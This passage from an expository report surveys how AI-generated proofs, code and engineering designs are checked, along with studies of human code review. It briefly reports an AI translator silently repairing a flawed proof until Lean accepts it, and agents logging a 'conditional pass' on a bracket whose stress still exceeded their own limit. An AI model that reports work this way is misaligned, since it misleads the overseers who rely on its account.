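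GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar case from December. OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the topology of an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. The Lean proof shows that one exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also give an argument that there are infinitely many, a broader claim than the one Lean checked.

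A theorem's definitions can take much longer to inspect than its statement. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement takes a few lines, but its meaning depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the best evidence for the definitions was that the proof went through. Most mistakes in defining the listed groups would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a successful proof doesn't replace reading the definitions.

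Someone also has to be able to run the checker. After Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that people are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that current methods of independent checking are too slow for them.

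A valid Lean proof of a theorem may leave the written proof unchecked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compare OpenAI's written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up with the accompanying Lean proof, and find that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may quietly repair or replace it until Lean accepts the result. Lean then confirms the theorem but not the paper's explanation of why it is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language. This limits what an automatic translator can guarantee for every text, but a person can still compare one theorem with its Lean version.

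Many mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as confirm that it is correct. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that he regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. At Axiom, human mathematicians write an academic explanation to accompany each formal proof, according to *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026).

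A checked proof can establish that a theorem is true, but not that any of its authors could answer a question about it. Conferences face this problem on a larger scale. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major theory conferences, is becoming more common. Feige argues that conferences, journals and repositories should re-examine their roles and change their policies in response.

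### Which engineering properties a proof can cover

A proof can cover a property if someone can state exactly what would violate it. For software, such properties include returning the right output for every input, never reading another program's memory, and never letting two processes wait for each other forever. Some style rules qualify too. Claude Opus 4.8's misuse of `LOG_WARNING()` did not change what the program printed, but a tool could check that every warning goes through that function.

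A proof doesn't cover properties that nobody stated, even if they would have been easy to state. The insertion sort above satisfies its specification for any list, but it needs about n²/4 comparisons on average to sort n numbers. At a billion comparisons a second, sorting ten billion numbers would take roughly 800 years. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the original tests, only 6 passed. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The translation may account for some of the failures, because Python is slow.

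Developers can specify a limit on the number of steps a program takes. A limit in seconds is harder to prove, because the time also depends on the processor, the memory and whatever else the machine is doing. The proof then needs a mathematical model of the hardware, and it holds only as far as the model is accurate. Proofs about physical products have the same limitation. An engineer can prove that the calculated stress in a beam stays below a limit for every load on a list, but still has to measure whether the equations describe the actual steel and judge whether the list contains the right loads.

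Other requirements have no exact definition. Developers want code that a newcomer can understand and error messages that help people fix the problem. A specification can limit the length of a function or require that an error message name the unsupported type, as one of SWE-Gate's tasks did. But a message can satisfy such a rule and still confuse its reader.

Tests are also useful for checking the specification itself. Each VeriContest problem comes with altered cases that a correct specification must reject, similar to the altered outputs that exposed the gap in GPT-4's specification for common elements. Running such cases can reveal a weak specification before anyone spends time on a proof.

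## How are AI-generated designs for physical products checked?

Engineers check most physical designs by calculation and simulation before they build anything, because prototypes take time and money to build. For these checks, the verifier is a program that solves equations for how the product will bend, heat up or vibrate, plus a set of limits that the results must meet. The equations only model the product, so a design can pass every simulated check and still fail in use.

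### One bracket, from photograph to redesign

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) gave a group of AI agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket. The agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, had to estimate the bracket's dimensions, simulate it under load, check it against design rules and improve the design if it failed. This took 22 minutes and cost about $1.

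The first check was on the geometry. One agent built a three-dimensional model, and another compared it with the photograph, counted the holes and looked for gaps where the parts joined. The model passed, but when Wilke measured the real bracket, its arms were 150 mm long rather than the model's 125 mm, and its steel was 3 mm thick rather than 2.5 mm. Five of the ten dimensions fell outside the 15% margins the agent had given for its estimates. A geometry check finds missing holes and broken surfaces, but it can pass a model whose dimensions are wrong.

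By luck, these errors did little harm. A bracket's deflection (how far its tip drops) depends on the cube of the ratio of its length to its thickness, and the agent had underestimated both by the same proportion. If it had underestimated only the thickness, it would have overestimated the deflection by about 73%.

The agents then checked the bracket against the design rules. Nobody had told them what the shelf would carry, so they assumed 200 N, the weight of about 20 kg, spread along the arm. They calculated a stress of 480 MPa at the bend. The limit was 133 MPa, which is the steel's assumed yield strength (the stress at which it starts to bend permanently) divided by a safety factor of 1.5. The tip dropped 10.77 mm, compared with a limit of 2.5 mm. Because the bracket had failed, the agents doubled its thickness to 5 mm. This brought the deflection within the limit, but the system recorded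 a "conditional pass" even though the stress, at 156.6 MPa, was still above the system's own limit.

Wilke did not test a bracket under load. The simulation predicts that the original bracket would reach the 2.5 mm limit at 46 N, so someone could check this by spreading 4.7 kg along the arm and measuring the drop. That would test the dimensions, the steel and the mounting together, although a single test wouldn't show how much brackets vary or how they age.

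### A hand calculation that exposes a unit error

Many simulation programs do not track units. They accept plain numbers and rely on the user to keep the units consistent, so an AI agent that writes the input file can make a unit mistake without triggering an error message.

A simple formula can reveal the mistake. For a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end with a load at the other, the tip deflects by

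δ = PL³ / (3EI)

Here P is the load, L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Take a load of 1,000 N, a length of 2 m, a stiffness of 70 GPa (typical of aluminium) and a second moment of area of 8 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴:

δ = (1,000 × 2³) / (3 × 70 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁻⁶) = 8,000 / 1,680,000 ≈ 0.0048 m

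The tip should move about 4.8 mm. If the simulation gives 4.8 m, more than twice the length of the beam, the factor of exactly 1,000 suggests a unit mistake. For example, a model in newtons and millimetres needs a stiffness of 70,000 N/mm². If the agent copies "70" from a data sheet that uses GPa, the simulated beam is 1,000 times too flexible. The calculation could also be right, with millimetres mislabelled as metres in the report.

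Whether the engineer catches a wrong entry depends on which result they check. The stress in this beam does not depend on the material's stiffness, so the stress value would be correct even with the wrong stiffness entered. Similarly, when the agents lowered the stiffness of the steel in Wilke's bracket to 190 GPa, the deflection rose from 10.77 to 11.34 mm, but the peak stress did not change.

Hand calculations are less useful for finding small errors. For the bracket, a simple beam formula gave a deflection of 7.5 mm, while the simulation gave 10.77 mm. Wilke attributes the difference to flexing at the bend and around the screw holes. This is plausible, because the deflection fell to 6.59 mm when the agents fixed the whole back of the bracket to the wall. But the system accepted any deflection between 3 and 25 mm, so it would also have accepted a result that was wrong by a factor of two.

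### Mesh convergence

Finite element analysis, the usual method for simulating stress, divides a product into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, and computes an approximate solution. Smaller elements usually give a better approximation but take more computation. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis on finer meshes until the result they need almost stops changing. The table shows two invented cases.

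| Element size | Stress at a rounded corner | Stress at a perfectly sharp corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 180 MPa | 180 MPa |
| 2 mm | 195 MPa | 247 MPa |
| 1 mm | 199 MPa | 338 MPa |

At the rounded corner, each mesh refinement removes about three quarters of the remaining error, and the computed stress approaches 200 MPa. If the limit were 190 MPa, the design would pass on the coarsest mesh but fail on the finer ones. A computed stress below the limit is therefore weak evidence that a design is safe until someone has refined the mesh.

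The stress values at the sharp corner never converge, because the equations give an infinite stress there. Real corners are slightly rounded and real steel yields, so the engineer has to model those details or assess the stress some distance from the corner.

The bracket simulation had both kinds of result. Refining the mesh from 35,591 to 171,504 points reduced the deflection by less than 3%, from 11.06 to 10.77 mm, but raised the peak stress by 42%, from 1,166 to 1,651 MPa. The peak was at the edge of a screw hole, where the model held the steel perfectly rigid. The agents identified this and based their verdict on the hand-calculated stress of 480 MPa at the bend, which Wilke reports was consistent with the simulated average there. It takes at least three meshes to show that the changes in a result are shrinking as the mesh is refined.

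A converged result can still be wrong, because refining the mesh makes the answer more precise but doesn't correct an error in the bracket's load or length.

### Four different claims about a simulation

Someone who calls a simulation "verified" or "trusted" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| The solver solves its equations correctly | It reproduces problems with known answers |
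| Evidence supports its use | Its predictions match measurements of similar products |
| The tool is formally qualified | Its developers and users have met a standard for a stated use |
| The model suits the question | An engineer can justify the loads, supports and material behaviour |

*PDE-Agents* (2026) tested whether a solver was correct by running problems with exact solutions on five meshes, halving the element size each time. In theory, the error should fall with the square of the element size, and the measured exponents were 2.04 and 2.00 in two cases. In a third, the method could represent the solution exactly, so only rounding errors remained. Such tests are especially important if AI wrote the solver. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) identified six kinds of failure in the checks that AI agents ran on their own finite element programs.

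A solver may correctly solve equations that describe a product badly, so its users also need evidence from measurements. US rules for large aircraft allow structural analysis only for types of structure for which experience has shown it to be reliable, and require tests for the rest.

DO-330 is an aviation standard for qualifying the software tools that teams use to develop or check aircraft software. A team has to qualify a tool if the tool replaces or automates a required step and the team does not verify its output in another way. The standard has five levels of rigour, depending on what the tool does and how dangerous an undetected error could be. Qualification covers only a stated use in a particular project. A team can leave a code-writing AI unqualified if it fully verifies the code by other means, but it may then have to qualify the verification tools.

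Whether the model suits the question depends on the product and its use. Wilke's agents simulated three ways of attaching the bracket to the wall, and the peak stress ranged from 799 to 2,024 MPa. None of the three allowed for screws pulling out of plasterboard, which may be how a real shelf fails. The model also assumed that steel springs back however far it bends. A model with that assumption can show that the bracket is overloaded, but can't predict its shape after it has yielded.

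These errors need different checks. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system with three checks. One compares the solver's results with reference results for ten standard cases. Another looks for inputs that the language model has misread, such as mistaking the length of one span of a beam for its total length or getting the direction of a load wrong. The third compares the results with the limits in the design code.

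### What "certifiable" means for a floating wind foundation

A larger example comes from Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*. Their system designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model turned written requirements into a specification and decided which engineering program to run next, and those programs did the numerical work:

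1. An optimiser removed steel from lightly stressed regions and added it to heavily stressed ones.
2. The system scaled the resulting layout to the size of the turbine.
3. Another optimiser adjusted the diameters and wall thicknesses to reduce weight.
4. A simulator calculated the combined effects of wind, waves, mooring lines and the turbine's controls.

The design had to meet fixed limits throughout. In operation, the platform could tilt by no more than 5° on average and 10° at most. No part could exceed its permitted load. The structure had to avoid resonating with the turning rotor and resist fatigue for 25 years with a safety factor of three. When a program failed or the design broke a limit, the system changed the settings or dimensions and repeated the step.

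A further check, the Automated Reviewer, scored each candidate out of 100, and the search could stop only when a candidate scored 85 or above. Power capacity, steel use and cost made up 70% of the score, constructability 15% and fatigue life 15%. The score therefore mostly measures economy, and the fixed limits are the main check on safety. The researchers compared the scores with separate ratings based on classification rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717, but they used the same group of about 11 existing projects to calibrate the reviewer and to test it.

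The best design used 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 people had developed over two years. Its estimated cost was also 8.1% lower, which suggests that the cost estimate largely follows the weight of steel. The design is still an early concept, whereas TuQiang is more developed, and detailed design could change the figures.

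"Certifiable" here means that one design received Approval in Principle from the China Classification Society, which assesses ships and offshore structures. This approval confirms that a concept is feasible and meets the relevant rules at that stage. The society's experts asked for clarification in three rounds, and the researchers supplied further analyses and revised the design before it passed. It still needs detailed design, inspection during construction and final type approval. The system does not produce welding plans, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the effects of breaking waves requires tests in a wave basin or far more demanding simulations.

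They also say the approval proves that a score of 85 predicts regulators' decisions, but a single case cannot show this. By the formula for error-free audits, one success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. They submitted only one design, which scored 91, so it is unknown whether the society would have rejected designs that scored below 85.

### How often AI-generated designs pass

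Benchmarks give a broader picture of AI's design ability than single successes do. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks from nine fields, including control systems, structures and robotics. Many designs can solve each task, so a program extracts the proposed parameters or code, runs a simulation or other test, and checks whether the design meets every requirement.

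The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4%. On a subset of 71 tasks, it reached almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback. The feedback came from the same evaluation that graded the final design, so the setup was similar to a coding agent that has access to its tests. Guo and colleagues examined the failures of three models and found missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints much more often than arithmetic mistakes.

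Newer models do much better on tasks of this kind, but how much better depends on the standard. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier engineering benchmarks as close to saturation, noting that the best agent beats the baseline on 97.9% of the tasks in one of them, Frontier-Eng. But Frontier-Eng can also award medals for reaching higher thresholds. On that scale, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, measured 39.1 out of 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on held-back tasks, and at most 50.4 after they improved the software around the model.

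PLE itself has 85 tasks modelled on paid engineering work, such as sizing the cables for a building from dozens of drawings and documents. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 50.6% on average. This does not mean that half of its designs were usable. For most tasks that ask for an optimised design, the score is

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

where p is the share of constraints that the design meets, and O′ measures its quality, such as how cheap it is. G is 1 if the design meets every constraint on safety and feasibility, and 0 otherwise. A design that meets 91% of the constraints but violates one on safety still scores about 36%.

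Violations of this kind were common. On the tasks that engineers and AI had written together, the items Claude Opus 5.5 delivered met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every essential constraint. Even a low failure rate on each constraint can produce this gap. For example, a design with a 91% chance of meeting each of ten independent constraints has only a 39% chance of meeting all ten.

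### Chip design

Chip designers depend heavily on automated checks because they can't rewire a chip after manufacture, and a new production run is slow and expensive. They describe a digital chip in code, which software translates into logic gates. Three methods of checking are well established.

The first is simulation with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated chip and examines its outputs. Designers measure coverage to judge how thorough the testbench is. Code coverage is the share of the code that the testbench has run. Functional coverage is the share of listed situations that have occurred, such as new data arriving when a buffer is full. Both can reach 100% even if the testbench never compares an output with the correct value, and neither reveals a situation that nobody listed.

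Formal equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. These three lines describe a switch that should output `a` when `s` is 1 and `b` when `s` is 0:

```verilog
assign y = s ? a : b;            // the designer's code
assign y = (s & a) | (~s & b);   // equivalent gates
assign y = (s & a) | b;          // wrong for s=1, a=0, b=1
```

For single-bit inputs, the last version is wrong in only one of eight cases, and an equivalence checker would report that case. Larger circuits have too many cases to simulate, so an equivalence checker analyzes the logic instead, as proof tools do for software. But if the designer's code is wrong, gates that reproduce the mistake will pass the check.

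Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the best model passed 47.2% of the digital hardware tasks, while no model passed any of the five tasks on analog chips, which process continuously varying signals. For circuit boards, which connect finished chips and other components, the pass rate depends on the type of check. *HWE-Bench* (2026) reports that AI-generated boards had an average pass rate of 71.8% on fixed rules about components and connections, but 58.7% when simulations tested how the circuits behaved.

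The difference is larger for photonic chips, which carry signals as light. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) sets 16 open-ended design tasks and 10 tasks based on published devices. An open-ended design must first pass a design-rule check, which confirms that a factory could make the shapes. Where relevant, another check compares the connections in the layout with those in the circuit diagram. A design that fails a required check does not reach the performance simulation. The AI agents cannot see or change the evaluator, which rebuilds each final design and measures it independently.

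GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of those designs met every performance target or missed it by no more than 5%. Across all 26 tasks, no model passed more than five. GPT-6 Astra's trial designs for the open-ended tasks had triggered 148 error reports, so the agents had corrected many errors along the way. The agents were much better at fixing rule violations than at finding designs that performed well. Momeni and colleagues add that a design that passes may still be hard to manufacture or may behave differently in a physical experiment.

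## How well do people check AI work?

The checks in earlier sections all depend at some point on people who approve a specification, audit a sample of training data or review a pull request.

### What people do when they check

People may read an output line by line, run it, look closely at a few parts, work out their own answer and compare, or trust it without checking. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they check at least some of the time, but only 13% said they always do. A quarter said they compare the output with another source, such as a search engine. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which will miss any error that seems right to them. Some said checking would defeat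 the purpose of using AI, which was to save time.

Programmers report stricter checking habits. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through critical cases is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
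| They would block approval while still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They would pause the review if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

For AI-written code, they also gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. More of them said they would rewrite part of any complicated logic to check it.

Their behaviour may not match these answers. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to follow 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But they did not read them more thoroughly: the jumps between the points they looked at, which get shorter when someone reads closely, stayed about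 the same length. The study did not measure whether participants found more faults.

In an experiment summarised by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether they would accept a proposed code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

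In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The developers started using AI at different times. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. For example, if an adopter's output rose by 50% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be an increase of about 36% (1.5/1.1). This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

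Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He et al. attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to adopting AI and continuing to use it. The rest of the rise affected all developers at about the same time, so the study's design cannot show how much of it was due to AI.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The review figures compare the whole company before and after, without a control group. The third row is calculated from the share of pull requests that people reviewed.

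| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| No person reviewed | 11% | 32% |
| An AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment as before. The share of pull requests with such an approval stayed the same because the total number of pull requests also grew.

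For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 at the end. The number that received human comments rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all.

Despite this, the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. One explanation is that human review mattered less than people assumed. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 15% of the changes resulting from code review were functional, while most improved things like structure and documentation. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people would have found.

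The other explanation is that the revert rate doesn't capture damage that appears slowly. Developers usually revert a change when someone notices a serious fault soon after the merge. They are less likely to revert a duplicated function or an awkward design, which may only make later work harder. The 15% figure fits this explanation too. If reviewers mostly improve structure and documentation, less review would mainly harm those and hardly change the revert rate.

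The flat rate calls for some caution. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, although output grew faster. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The share of AI-authored pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, which means that much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended.

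He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower harm. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to trace later faults and maintenance work back to individual changes, and compare the changes that people had reviewed closely with the ones they had not.

### Whether review is becoming shallower elsewhere

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Many described similar pressure. The last two columns show how many said each problem had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

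| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Of the reviewers surveyed, 71% said they now focus more on higher-level matters such as design and intent. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools had already dealt with minor problems, while others said they had too much code to read in detail. Only 9% of the developers invited to the survey responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

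The evidence from public code repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Their rate was about 40% in repositories active throughout the study.

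In a different sample of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. AI-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

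There is more consistent evidence that reviewers write fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines in Bodkin and colleagues' data had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for other pull requests. Those other pull requests probably include AI-written code too, since the researchers could detect AI use only where it left a trace.

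Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew 2.83 times. Multiplying these figures suggests that comments per contributor were between 1.0 and 1.3 times their earlier level. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of pull requests. But it resembles what happened at the company that doubled its output, where the median reviewer wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code grew.

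### More code but few more releases

If people can check only a limited amount of work, faster code generation should increase finished work by less than it increases code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts shared code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

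Developers who used autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside them and coding agents that work alone increased their commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users). Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI does not replace, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They model each stage of production as a combination of AI output and human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

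Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code produced with AI, and H is human effort, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how poorly one input substitutes for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Raising X to 2.8, as with commits, increases Y by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26%. Once X is at 2.8, a 10% increase in human effort adds almost 10% to output.

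The study did not measure how much of the bottleneck was due to checking. Deciding what to build, finding users and supporting a product also take time, and demand for more software may be limited. The estimates leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

### Why people miss errors

Even people who are trying to find errors often miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem in the AI's.

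According to the formula for imperfect verifiers, if 20% of the AI's ratings were wrong before such a check, about 13% of those the experts accepted would still be wrong. Scientific peer review has similar limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts.

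One cause of poor checking is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it less. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person accepts something wrong that the system proposed, such as a duplicated routine. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something the system left out, such as a missing test. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues showing that higher AI accuracy does not automatically improve the joint performance of people and AI.

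Spinellis also points out that reviewers can approve code they wrongly believe they understand. Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves usually find out if they've misunderstood it, because their change doesn't work. Reviewers don't get that warning when an AI-written change has already passed its tests.

Fluent presentation makes this worse, because AI-written code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to analyse 3,100 blog posts and online discussions, and found this concern throughout. Practitioners argued that reviewers read polished code less closely and approve it sooner. The researchers mapped 67 proposed relationships from these accounts, which reflect what practitioners believe and have not yet been tested. The effect is plausible, though, and language models that check mathematics have a similar weakness, accepting more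 wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them.

Reviewers may also lack the context they need to recognise a mistake. When a colleague writes a change, a reviewer can ask why it works as it does and use the colleague's past work to decide how closely to look. Developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that authors sometimes could not explain their own AI-written changes, and that an author's record no longer showed how much care had gone into the code. A reviewer who doesn't know what a change was meant to do can judge whether the code is consistent, but not whether it does what someone needed. However, written descriptions of changes seem to have improved. In the survey, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20% said they had become more common.

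Finally, serious faults may be rare. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, as Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 for visual searches. If one change in 100 has a serious fault, someone who reviews ten changes a week will encounter one about every ten weeks. Most of the time, a superficial review will seem to have worked as well as a careful one. Reviewers also rarely learn about the faults they miss, unless someone later traces a failure back to the change.

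*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a related experiment with AI reviewers. When told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, they checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they had the true rate, they checked sources every time and no wrong figure reached the client. The experiment shows that an understated error rate can make AI reviewers miss errors they would otherwise catch, but it does not show how people would react.

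### What helps people check

One remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked them less than easier interfaces. These measures also take time. Working out an answer independently may be worthwhile for a critical calculation, but doing it for every change would remove much of the benefit of using AI. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents rewrite only the most complicated part of a program, which takes less time.

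Another remedy is to attach information about how the AI produced the work, though labels alone have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants inspected and repaired AI-written code. Telling participants where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that it also increased their mental workload, and that participants could not reliably recognise AI-written code without help. In Singh and colleagues' larger experiment, labels made no clear difference.

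The original prompt may be more useful to a reviewer than a label, because the reviewer can compare the code with it. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the attached prompt in their review, and some of them treated it as a requirement that the code had to meet. The researchers did not test whether using the prompt helped participants find faults. A prompt can mislead a reviewer if it misstates what the user needed. Test results and a list of the cases someone has checked would be stronger evidence, if the reviewer can tell which claims a person has confirmed and which only the AI has made.

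Smaller changes should also be easier to review. Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more incorrect code when it was complex, which supports this indirectly, but they did not test whether splitting a large change into smaller ones helps. Splitting a change can also hide faults in how its parts work together. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers had more changes to read and the changes were typically longer.

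Newman and colleagues asked developers which of 14 measures had helped most, allowing each to choose two. The most popular, chosen by 27%, was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent was chosen by 26%, and blocking changes that were too large or complex by 11%. These are developers' opinions, and the study did not measure whether reviewers found more faults.

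An organisation can measure how well a review works by planting errors, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a set of changes, and reviewers find 10 of them along with 15 genuine faults. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about half of them, so around 15 remain. But *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted faults can be easier to find, which would make the estimate too optimistic. The team also has to remove every planted fault before release. Seeding might keep reviewers alert by making faults less rare, but the experiments described here used planted errors only to measure detection and did not test whether planting them improves it.

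People may also check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without using AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until someone could.

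The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has had no real-world trial. The audits would test whether people understand the work, not whether the work is correct, so a team could pass and still have missed a fault in its code.

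## Can one AI system check another's work?

People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so developers increasingly have a model check it first. At the company that doubled its output, AI tools eventually reviewed about 84% of pull requests. This can work even when the same model generates and checks the work, because finding a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. But checking helps much more if the checker has information the generator lacked, and the common arrangements differ in where that information comes from.

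| Arrangement | What it can add to the generator's own answer |
|---|---|
| A model judge grades the output with a scoring guide | The guide, and a fresh reading |
| A critic lists possible faults for a person | Places to look, and the person's own knowledge |
| An agent runs the output and probes it | The results of those runs |
| Several models vote | Whatever the other models learned differently |
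| Two models argue before a judge | Objections from a model that is trying to find them |

### Judges that only read the work

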